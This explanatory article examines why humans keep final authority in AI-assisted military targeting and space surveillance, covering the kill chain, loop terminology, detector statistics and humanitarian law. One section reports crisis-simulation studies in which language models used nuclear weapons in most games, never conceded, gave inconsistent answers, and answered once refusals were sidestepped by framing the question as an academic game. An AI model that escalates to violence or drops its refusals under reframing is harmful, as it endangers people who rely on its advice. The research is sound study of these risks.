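# Why human operators keep the final say in AI-assisted military and space operations

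## What does it mean for a human operator to have the final say?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort what their sensors collect, combine it into a picture of who is where, and suggest what to do next. Most of them also maintain that a person still decides whether to use force. AI's role is already large. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that US forces fighting Iran in 2026 had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, as Task & Purpose reported in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. The human role is harder to define, because "a person decides" can describe either a general who spent an afternoon on a target list or a lieutenant who had a few seconds to decide whether to press a button.

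### From sensor to order

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a drone's camera picks up a long vehicle under some trees, and software flags it as a probable mobile missile launcher. Someone has to decide whether to destroy it before it drives away.

US forces work through such a problem in six steps, known as the targeting cycle or "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The first four names date from 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

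In the find step, analysts sort the detection. The Department of Defense's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), lets them send it forward for quick action, pass it to a slower planning process, discard it, or keep looking. If they send it forward, the fix step begins. Staff turn more sensors on the vehicle and combine the data (sensor fusion) until they have a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the launcher will stay exposed. Then they track it. If they lose it, they will probably have to fix it again.

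The decision falls in the fourth step, called "target". Staff check the launcher against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and the list of sites they may not strike. They choose a weapon, estimate the damage to anything nearby and make a recommendation, which someone with the authority approves or refuses. In the engage step, the order goes to the crew, who must receive and understand it. They keep checking the target's identity during the attack because a change on the ground may affect the decision. The assessment that follows covers whether the weapon hit and whether to recommend another strike.

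Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing require mostly surveillance and intelligence work, while targeting and engaging require labour and decisions. Advocates of military AI want to divide the work between machine and person along roughly these lines. The steps can merge, though. If the aircraft that spots the launcher also carries a missile, the manual allows for a much shorter approval process, and a single aircraft may carry out the whole sequence.

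The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* notes that the cycle also covers non-destructive acts, including space operations. When software warns a satellite operator of an approaching object and recommends moving out of its way, the operator has to locate the object, track it, decide, send the command and check whether it worked. Moving is not automatically the safe choice. *Space Force CTIO*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of a 2023 talk by the Space Force's technology chief, lists among the hazards satellites that react to nonexistent threats, wasting resources and possibly creating debris.

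### In, on and out of the loop

The usual way to describe the person's place in all this is "the loop". Human Rights Watch set out three versions in 2012, which DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, takes as a starting point. Applied to the launcher they look like this:

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Examines the recommendation and approves or refuses this strike | No strike |
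| Human on the loop | Watches the system choose and attack, and can stop it | The strike goes ahead |
| Human out of the loop | Sets the area, the hours and the kind of target beforehand | The strike goes ahead unwatched |

The difference in the last column matters most. If an operator in the loop is distracted, the force misses an opportunity, but if an operator on the loop is distracted, the system can kill people standing next to a vehicle it mistook for a launcher. An operator on the loop also has to spot the occasional bad case in a stream that mostly looks fine, rather than judge one case at a time.

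Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on where people choose to draw the loop. Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British defence training card, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and steers itself in. The pilot is in the loop if it is drawn around the decision to launch, but not if it is drawn around the final approach. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Problem defining autonomous weapons*, makes the related complaint that humans will always decide to use these systems, so talking about a human in some loop lets everyone avoid the hard questions.

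US policy mostly avoids the phrase "final say". The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) instead distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft can qualify. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop" and the operator-supervised subclass of autonomous weapons with "on the loop".

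The hardware alone does not determine whether a human has the final say. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which a person engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. The arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each target.

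DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using terms like "in the loop", partly because they set no minimum for what the person must contribute. That complaint is fair, since someone who approves every strike without reviewing it is still in the loop. The terms remain usable if the speaker names the action (in the loop for *this launch*), but they describe only a person's place in the process, which isn't enough to give that person the final say.

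### What a real final say requires

An operator with the final say over the launcher needs the authority to decide, enough information to judge, time to do so, and a way to stop the attack. A military can supply any one of these without the others.

Decision authority is the recognised power to order or refuse an action, and the duty to answer for it. It comes from law, appointment and orders; expertise alone does not confer it. An analyst who recognises a launcher may know more about it than anyone else in the building and still have no right to order a strike.

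A red box marked "launcher, 91%" gives a commander only a conclusion. To judge it, the commander would need the images, the time the drone took them, a view of what is nearby, and some idea of what the software tends to mistake for launchers. The Pentagon directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. These requirements are sensible, but they concern the machine and can't guarantee a good view of the scene. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, published by ICRAC, a group that campaigns on robotic weapons, gives the example of a man firing a rifle who looks hostile until someone checks the surroundings and sees a wolf hunting his goats.

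Time limits how much of that information anyone can absorb, and it can also make even careful judgments out of date. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the situation that the commander judged no longer exists. The directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one.

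An operator's ability to stop an attack varies widely between weapons. Designers of an operator-supervised weapon must give its operators a way to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Land mines are at the other extreme. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, described them to Task & Purpose as difficult to control or recall once in place. The last chance to stop a missile that homes in by itself may come at release. On-the-loop supervision depends almost entirely on the ability to stop the weapon, which is of little use if the supervisor has no time to notice a mistake.

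### Who holds which decision

In the directive, "operator" means a person who operates a platform or weapon system, though the word is often used more loosely for all the humans involved. The operator in this narrow sense is only one of several people who make decisions about the launcher.

The analyst decides what the vehicle is, a factual judgment that everyone afterwards relies on. The commander decides whether to attack and by what means. For planned strikes, the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, approves, rejects or amends the list of targets. For strikes on fleeting targets, the same commander sets in advance the priorities, the acceptable risk and who may authorise an attack. The operator carries out the attack within those limits, and can hold fire if a bus pulls up beside the launcher.

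Political leaders decide whether to fight and under what restrictions. They also reserve for themselves the decision to use some weapons. Principles into Practice finds the phrase "in the loop" in only one place in US defence policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. That review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

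The person with the most authority over a strike is rarely the last person able to prevent it. A general may approve a launcher as a target in the morning, but by the afternoon, stopping the attack may depend on whether a drone crew feels free to call it off.

The decision can be deliberately divided among several people. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* suggests that, if the pace allows, one person should define the targeting criteria, another confirm the choice of target and a third confirm the decision to engage. A mistake then has to get past all three. This helps only if each person makes their own assessment, since three people reading the same red box add very little protection beyond one.

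### How a recommendation shapes a decision

Most of the software in the launcher story is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends but does not carry out the action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare such software with autonomous weapon systems in detail. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets during the attack itself, and it need not contain any AI (some definitions include land mines). Decision support can be used at any stage from the first target list to the damage assessment. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that people should judge particular uses of AI and not "AI" as a whole, so it further separates decision-support software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets.

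An autonomous weapon that mistakes a crane truck for a launcher attacks the truck, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) calls the first kind of harm direct and the second indirect.

Software can strongly influence a commander's decision even when its influence is indirect. Suppose it has sorted 400 vehicles from a day's footage and shown the commander twelve, with a launcher ranked first. The commander can refuse all twelve, but the other 388 never come up, and the ranking has already suggested where to look first. Blanchard and Bruun write that a system that prioritises targets influences which ones its user sees and concentrates on. They also cite an Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses mobile-phone location data to alert operators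 when a chosen person is at a given place. The alert doesn't order a strike, but it determines when and where operators consider one.

Developers make some of the choices even earlier, perhaps years before an officer sees the result. They define what a typical launcher looks like and set the confidence level at which the software flags a possible one.

### The case for people deciding, and two objections

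Many senior American officers think AI should help analysts do more while people keep making the decisions. They want this help partly because there are too few analysts. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they lacked the staff to process it. David Deptula, the principal attack planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, said that what matters most is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. His test is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which is also the wording of US policy.

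One objection is that people are too slow. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the defense of North America, told senators that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop in order to decide "at the speed of relevance". In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop each time an autonomous system makes a decision. DiNapoli quotes both men. Rivals add to the pressure. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace the human. Coffman offered little proof, but Just Security describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator.

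The other objection is that a person's approval of each strike may not mean much. Witnesses made this argument to Congress in September 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Blanchard and Bruun worry that the human will become a "passive approver", and ICRAC considers operators highly likely to accept a target that a computer suggests, an effect known as automation bias. The pace of targeting has added to this worry. Stanley's figure for the Iran war, 2,000 targets in 96 hours, averages one roughly every three minutes. The approvals weren't necessarily rushed, since many teams presumably worked at once and may have prepared much of the list beforehand. To judge whether the approvals were meaningful, we would need to know how many people were approving targets and how long each of them spent.

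The two objections are hard to answer together. A commander who responds to the charge of rubber-stamping by adding ten minutes of scrutiny to each of those 2,000 targets needs another 333 person-hours, which strengthens the objection that humans are too slow.

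## What can AI take over in sensing, fusion and simulation without taking the decision?

AI can give commanders more time for each decision by speeding up much of the work that comes before it, such as turning sensor readings into a picture, spotting what is odd in it and working out the options. Space surveillance is a good example because it involves all of these steps and much of its data is public. At each step, though, the people who build and configure the software make choices that affect what the decision-maker sees.

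### From observation to track

On each pass, a telescope or radar records only a satellite's direction, the time and perhaps its distance. Software groups several observations that seem to belong to one object and calculates an orbit that fits them. The result is a state vector, which gives the object's position and velocity at a given moment. The software then uses physics to predict where the object should appear next, with a margin of error that grows as the data ages. When a new observation arrives, the software checks for a known object whose predicted position is close enough, assigns the observation to it and corrects the orbit.

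Someone has to define how close an observation must be to a satellite's predicted position to count as a match. Suppose the predicted position has a standard error of 2 km. If the software accepts anything within 6 km, it will keep nearly all the correct observations but may also accept one that belongs to a neighbour 5 km away. If it accepts only observations within 2 km, it will reject about a third of the correct ones. A satellite that has fired its engine and turned up 10 km from its predicted position falls outside both limits. The catalogue then contains an unknown object and a missing satellite, and an analyst may have to work out that they are the same thing.

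The US Space Force uses a system called ATLAS for this work, and also to detect manoeuvres and plan what the sensors look at. Ayre reports in *ATLAS* that the system handled more than 22.4 million sets of orbital data in roughly six months from September 2025. That is about 120,000 a day, far too many for people to review one by one.

Planning the sensors' time means setting priorities, because a telescope pointed at one satellite isn't watching another. Objects low on the list get fewer updates, and some are lost. CelesTrak's *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)* (2026), a public list that draws on US military tracking, listed 2,056 of its 35,211 objects as lost in mid-November, though nearly all of those were debris. General Chance Saltzman, speaking as chief of the Space Force in September 2025, said that even a state vector several days old "is an issue". He wanted to get rid of the lost list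 because it "creates ideal conditions for operational surprise", according to Breaking Defense's *Beyond ‘potpourri’ of sensors* (2025).

### Merging tracks from several sensors

Suppose a radar and a telescope each produce a track in roughly the same place. Software first decides whether both tracks describe one object, with another closeness test, and then merges them. The usual method gives more weight to the more precise estimate, in proportion to one over the square of its error. If the radar puts the object 100 km along some line, give or take 1 km, and the telescope puts it at 104 km, give or take 2 km, the weights are 1 and ¼:

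(1 × 100 + ¼ × 104) ÷ (1 + ¼) = 100.8 km

The merged estimate has an error of about 0.9 km, which is better than either sensor achieved alone.

That improvement depends on engineers having rated each sensor's error correctly and on the two errors being independent. If they have underestimated the telescope's error, the combined estimate will sit too close to the telescope's reading. If both tracks come from the same radar pass but reached the software by different routes, the formula still reduces the calculated error from 1 km to 0.7 km, even though the second track adds no information.

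Fusion is still better than leaving people to sort through the data themselves. Lieutenant General David Miller, then head of Space Operations Command, warned that a person facing too much data "picks their favorite rather than leveraging the suite", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops*. Commands that plan strikes on the ground also face too much data, and Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence for them. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, cites media reports that Maven played a key part in the fast targeting in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

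### Flagging unusual behaviour

The simplest way to detect a satellite manoeuvre is to assume there wasn't one and check whether new measurements contradict the predicted orbit. The method in *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator* (2025) compares the confidence warranted in a new measurement with the confidence warranted in the predicted orbit, and flags a manoeuvre when the first is clearly higher. But satellites often move for routine reasons, such as holding their assigned positions, so software also needs a baseline of normal behaviour to pick out a suspicious approach.

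Kwon and Yoon (2026), in *PairWatch*, argue that most detectors go wrong by watching one satellite at a time. During an approach, the target may do nothing, while many harmless satellites elsewhere are firing their engines. They score detectors on a scale where 1 means that real approaches always score higher than harmless motion and 0.5 is chance. A standard single-satellite detector got 0.228. Their detector follows two satellites together, hour by hour over 14 days. It measures how fast the gap between them is changing, their relative speed and the angle between their orbits, and it looks for a deliberate approach followed by a deliberate retreat. They did not give the detector the distance between the satellites, since some harmless pairs fly closer together than an inspecting satellite and its target.

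In Kwon and Yoon's test, all 11 real approaches scored higher than all 82 routine cases, so a single threshold could separate the two groups. None of the rival methods did this. The margin was only 0.010, however, and Kwon and Yoon could find the right threshold because they already knew which cases were real. They also resampled their data 1,000 times and found the same separation every time. This was inevitable, because if every real case outranks every routine one, the same is true in any selection drawn from those cases. The resampling therefore doesn't support their claim that the small sample hadn't misled them. Catching 11 out of 11 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with missing almost a quarter of future approaches.

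Those 82 routine cases leave out one pair, TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, which are radar satellites that fly in formation, at times only 120 metres apart. The detector scored about 0.60 on this pair, because a friendly formation and a hostile approach can involve the same relative motion. An operator who knows about the pair can add it to a list of exceptions, but that list won't include a new formation.

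The researchers chose the label "adversarial" themselves. They describe the 11 real cases as approaches between Russian inspector satellites, and they count the detector's high score for China's Shijian-21 as a success, though that satellite was approaching a dead one from China's own BeiDou navigation system. Brigadier General Nick Hague of the Space Force told a 2026 conference that the service needs to know what a satellite is doing, who owns it and "whether its maneuvers constitute a threat", Aerospace America reported. A detector like this one helps show what a satellite is doing, but it can't settle whether the maneuvers are a threat.

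### Twenty real cases among 47,360

Rare events cause trouble even for a detector that works as advertised. ESA (2026), the European Space Agency, puts the number of regularly tracked objects at about 47,360. Suppose that 20 of them deserve attention today, and that a detector catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 19 true alerts and 473 false ones:

19 ÷ (19 + 473) ≈ 3.9%

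So about 24 of every 25 alerts are wrong. Even with CelesTrak's lower count of 35,211 objects, only about 5% of alerts would be real.

Requiring a second detector to agree before anyone gets an alert removes most false alerts, if it is just as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently. The second detector confirms 95% of the 19 true alerts, leaving 18, but repeats only 1% of the 473 false ones, leaving about 5. This raises the share of alerts that are real to 79%, but the pair misses about two of the 20 real cases, while the first detector alone missed one.

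The jump depends on the detectors being independent. If a communications satellite made a routine burn three days ago and the catalogue still holds its old orbit, a detector that compares a fresh observation with that orbit will raise an alert. A second detector with completely different code will also raise one if it uses the same old orbit.

| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
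|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 19 | 473 | 4% |
| Two, with independent errors | 18 | 5 | 79% |
| Two, with a tenth of the first one's false alerts caused by shared stale data | 18 | 52 | 26% |
| Two, with all errors shared | 19 | 473 | 4% |

The third row is the most worrying because a small amount of shared data causes most of the errors. Adding a third detector that reads the same catalogue would hardly help, but pointing another telescope at the satellite would. Stale data isn't limited to space operations, and was also involved in the Minab strike of the Iran war.

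A single detector can still be very useful for directing an analyst's work even if 96% of its alerts are false. If an analyst needs five minutes for each object, checking the whole catalogue takes nearly 4,000 hours, while checking only the 492 alerts takes 41. But if those alerts automatically triggered evasive manoeuvres, hundreds of satellites would burn fuel unnecessarily.

### What the Space Force wants, and what RAND recommends

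Saltzman said the Space Force gets so much data that its analysts "are overwhelmed anyway", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He wants machines to collect and process the data, show analysts what has the highest priority, and arrange it so that they can make the decision. Stanford Space Law Society's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Empower Intelligence Analysis in the Space Domain*, by a Space Force officer, adds that the growing number of Chinese launches makes it harder for analysts to tell commercial activity from military.

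In Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, Bartley Stewart, data and AI officer at the command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, sorts its AI tools into three tiers. Enterprise AI covers general tools that anyone in the department can use, much like a word processor. Functional AI serves one profession, for instance by helping procurement staff with purchasing rules. Mission-specific AI does one job for one unit, such as helping missile-warning operators identify the type of missile they are tracking. A mistake by an enterprise tool usually means a bad draft that someone corrects, while a mistake by a mission-specific tool could mislead an officer who has only minutes to act.

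Much of the time these tools could save is spent on work far removed from any decision to use force. *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator Phantom projects show human expertise remains central* (Leonard, 2026) describes a tool for military cyber teams, whose planning takes three to four months. The teams spend about three quarters of that time analysing requirements, writing reports and giving briefings. The software drafts the documents, and the user accepts or rejects each proposed change.

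Whether AI adds to people or replaces them depends on the job. Under the Space Force's plan for 2040, space domain awareness staff would grow by about 30% (Military Times, 2026), while satellite control units could have a "net decrease in dedicated personnel" (Defense One, 2026). The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, has already gone from about 17 people on a crew to three for an entire constellation. The promise that AI will extend what people can do is therefore more convincing for space domain awareness analysts than for satellite crews.

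RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the US military, studied analysts' sense-making for the Department of the Air Force. An article from the CIA (2026) describes sense-making as detecting patterns, forming hypotheses, weighing competing interpretations and judging how confident to be. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) examined how staff combine several kinds of intelligence to find, fix and track targets, and where AI might help. They concluded that analysts can and should learn the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate how it will fail. They also saw a continuing role for expert systems, an older form of AI, and advised the service to begin with tools that disrupt existing work as little as possible.

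They recommend that the Air Force assess risks early and choose few tools, because staff are tired of learning new ones. They also recommend planning for the possible loss of analysts' skills, partly by building datasets that train people to recognise useful data for themselves. The detector example suggests why this matters, since an analyst with 492 alerts has to reject 473 of them. That ability comes from having seen a great many satellites behaving normally. A new analyst who spent years looking only at the software's shortlist would get much less of that experience.

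### Comparing courses of action

Once operators have a picture of the situation, simulation can help them choose a response. It starts from a list of possible actions, such as moving a satellite or leaving it where it is when another approaches. Software simulates each action many times, varying unknowns such as what the approaching satellite will do next, then scores the outcomes and ranks the actions. Kelly Hammett, head of the Space Rapid Capabilities Office, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that operators of the new R2C2 control software can run a variety of cases, "decide the one you want, and then press the button". The software then uploads the whole series of manoeuvres.

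The ranking depends on numbers that someone supplied. Suppose a satellite has 120 months of service left and an unknown object is approaching. The simulation puts the chance of losing the satellite at 2% if it stays and 0.2% if it moves, and moving burns fuel worth two months of service. The average losses are:

Stay: 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 months

Move: 2 + 0.002 × 120 = 2.24 months

Moving comes out slightly ahead. If the danger of staying were 1.5%, the loss would be 1.8 months and staying would be better. Nobody can estimate the chance that a stranger means harm to within half a percentage point. The score also counts every month equally, though a commander might give up a year of peacetime service for one month in a war.

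A display that only recommended "move" would hide all this. It would be better for the software to do all the arithmetic, tell the operator that moving makes sense if the danger of staying is above about 1.9%, and let the operator judge whether it is.

Commands have begun using AI to generate options as well. In November 2025, US Space Command gathered more than 70 leaders to draft parts of its campaign order for 2026. Four teams tried three AI tools from different strategic angles, according to U.S. Space Command's *USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit* (2025). Participants chose the input documents and staff checked the output, a process one organiser called "AI generated, human curated". The event also used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to combine ideas.

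### What language models recommend in a crisis

Researchers have tested such models in simulated crises, and the results give reason for caution about asking them for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announced intention.

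Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and random accidents in the game twice escalated GPT-5.2's lower-level choices to it. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

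*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) put multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of the time. Nearly all of those choices were threats, and every model chose actual use less than 2% of the time.

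Models used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but almost never in the benchmark, partly because the games gave them more chances. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a game counted if a model used nuclear weapons in any of them, whereas each benchmark answer was a single choice. Payne's models were also trying to beat an opponent that kept escalating. We can't infer from either figure how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real staff officer, which would depend heavily on how the officer set up the question.

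Small changes to a question can greatly change a language model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a contest between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Several models refuse to answer a direct question about using such weapons, but all nine engaged when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. As Jensen and colleagues summarise the result, some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

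A model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation without knowing that the next run might contradict it.

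It is harder to say whether people would do better, because Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers and Payne's models played only each other. For a direct comparison with experts, both cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues of a crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarizes it as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another experiment from that period that also found escalation, with no model de-escalating over the course of a simulation. Those models are long out of date, and even the 2026 results apply only to the versions tested. A model's inconsistency is therefore a stronger reason not to take its advice on trust than any claim that it is more aggressive than human experts.

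### Does the filter already decide?

When AI does the preparation and people keep the decision, people can't judge what the software never shows them, like the 388 vehicles left off the launcher shortlist. Detecting patterns, generating explanations and recommending courses of action all involve leaving something out, and the foreword to an Army study from the Department of Defense (2026) predicts that AI will take a larger role in military decision-making by doing all three.

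Some objects get left out without any commander deciding that they don't matter. In July 2026 the US catalogue of objects in orbit ran out of five-digit numbers. New objects now get six-digit numbers, which don't fit the old two-line data format that Kwon and Yoon used. Any software that still relies on that format will miss every object catalogued since. Shortlists have a similar effect. Pairing all 47,360 tracked objects would produce about 1.1 billion pairs, so a working detector has to select which pairs to examine before it looks for anything suspicious.

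A list of options can also leave some out. In the benchmark's arms-control questions, the models could only cooperate or refuse. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample with "None of the above" added, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate under certain conditions. A commander who saw only the original results would have thought that cooperation and refusal were the only choices.

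Still, people filtered information long before computers did, and often badly. Miller's analysts pick their favourite source, and Votel's forces left information "on the floor". An analyst with 41 hours and no detector could check about 490 objects. If those were chosen at random, there would be only about a one-in-five chance that they included any of the 20 real cases. Analysts choose better than chance, but they would struggle to find 19, as the detector did. Rejecting software because it filters would leave more information unseen, and the reasons it was missed would be harder to examine.

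If a filter hides a suspicious satellite, the force loses a warning. The human decision is undermined more directly when the filter shows the satellite but hides the routine burn that would explain its movement. This makes a harmless satellite look threatening and pushes the operator, who believes the evidence is complete, towards acting. Software can reduce that risk by showing the best harmless explanation next to each alert, along with the age of the data.

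Commanders should set the detector's threshold, because it trades missed threats against analysts' time. Suppose engineers tighten the detector so that it wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless objects, and its catch rate falls to 70%. False alerts drop from 473 to 47, which saves analysts hours, but six of the 20 real threats now go unflagged. Commanders already make this kind of judgment when they set acceptable risk for strikes on fleeting targets. If a contractor sets the threshold and the commander never learns its value, part of the decision has passed to the contractor.

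Commanders would need to know how many real cases a given threshold would miss, which is difficult to find out. Checking a random 500 of the objects that the original detector did not flag would have only about a 1% chance of finding the one real case it missed. Running the detector on past approaches and counting how many it detects works better, but Kwon and Yoon had only 11 real ones to use.

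## Why should a person, and not a machine, authorise force?

The reasons for caution so far have mostly been faults in today's software, such as detectors that raise false alarms and language models that give different answers to the same question. Better engineering might fix both, but many people would still want humans to authorise force, for reasons of law, accountability, morality and politics. Only some of those reasons would disappear if machines became good enough.

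Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told a Senate committee in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." But Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. So it isn't obvious that following the law requires humans to make the decisions.

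### What the law demands of an attacker

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits what anyone may attack and how. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Three of these rules matter most here.

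Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. An enemy soldier moving a rifle, for example, may be about to put it down and surrender, or about to raise it and shoot. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this body of law, warns in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the two movements could look similar to a machine's sensors, although the law prohibits an attack in the first case and allows it in the second.

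Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten cleaners, secretaries and other civilians inside. Wood supposes that the centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths, so a bomb that destroyed the whole building would be proportionate. If the building held only a payroll office, ten deaths would probably be excessive. The rule gives no formula for arriving at 20, so someone has to weigh lives against a military gain that nobody can measure in lives.

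The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. For example, attackers might plan a strike on a hotel that is a lawful target because enemy troops are staying there for one night. If they learn at dawn that the troops have left, they must do all they can to cancel the strike.

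Opponents of autonomous weapons use these rules to build an argument along these lines:

1. Each rule calls for a judgment about particular people or objects at a particular place and time.
2. The law addresses those judgments to human beings, such as "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
3. When a weapon selects its own target, no human being makes that judgment about that target.
4. Therefore a person must authorise each use of force.

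The Red Cross accepts roughly the first three steps but not the last. In its view, an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that person must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. This is possible only with tight limits on the type of target, the area and the time. Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that a civilian lorry resembling the target will drive into the area. The chance is about 0.3% if the weapon searches for ten minutes and 38% if it searches for 24 hours. A commander could responsibly approve the short search but not the long one, even with the same weapon and target.

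The ICRC doubts that any such limits would be enough for weapons that target people directly, because a person's legal status can change within seconds. It wants a treaty to ban these weapons.

### A human decision or a lawful result?

Wood thinks critics of autonomous weapons misread the law, which binds the people who fight and not their equipment. A rifle can't tell a soldier from a civilian either. The Protocol protects an enemy who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. Enemies usually do this with a recognised gesture, such as laying down arms and raising both hands, which Wood says machines can reliably identify. The law also judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. It doesn't require the pilot of a fast jet to notice a wounded soldier in a trench, even if an infantryman in that trench would see him.

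Wood adds a second weapon to the command-centre case, a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. It would probably kill three to five of the civilians, because it would mistake some mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols, while the bomb would kill all of the civilians inside. Since attackers must minimise civilian harm, Wood concludes that choosing the bomb would be illegal. In this case the law would require the attackers to let a machine pick the targets.

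That conclusion depends on there being only two weapons. Suppose the attackers also have a version of the drone with a video link, which needs an operator's approval before it fires at anyone out of uniform. If the operator recognises most of the mops, this version kills fewer civilians, and by Wood's reasoning the law requires it wherever it is feasible. The ICRC similarly says that the rule on precautions may oblige attackers to use a weapon that allows a person to intervene, if using it is feasible and reduces harm. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, US legal guidance adds a duty to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. That presumption should count against a drone that fires at people because they might be carrying rifles.

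The rule on precautions can require a human check or count against one, depending on whether the check saves civilians. It can count against a check by an operator who approves everything, because that check adds only delay.

Whether an attack is lawful depends on the choice someone made with the information they had, not simply on the result. A lawful attack can kill civilians, and someone who fires blindly into a town breaks the law even if the shells happen to hit only soldiers. The law therefore requires a human decision, but that decision may be to release a weapon within certain limits, without choosing each target. This is also US policy. According to a congressional summary reproduced by Danzin in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, human judgment over the use of force doesn't mean manual control of the weapon.

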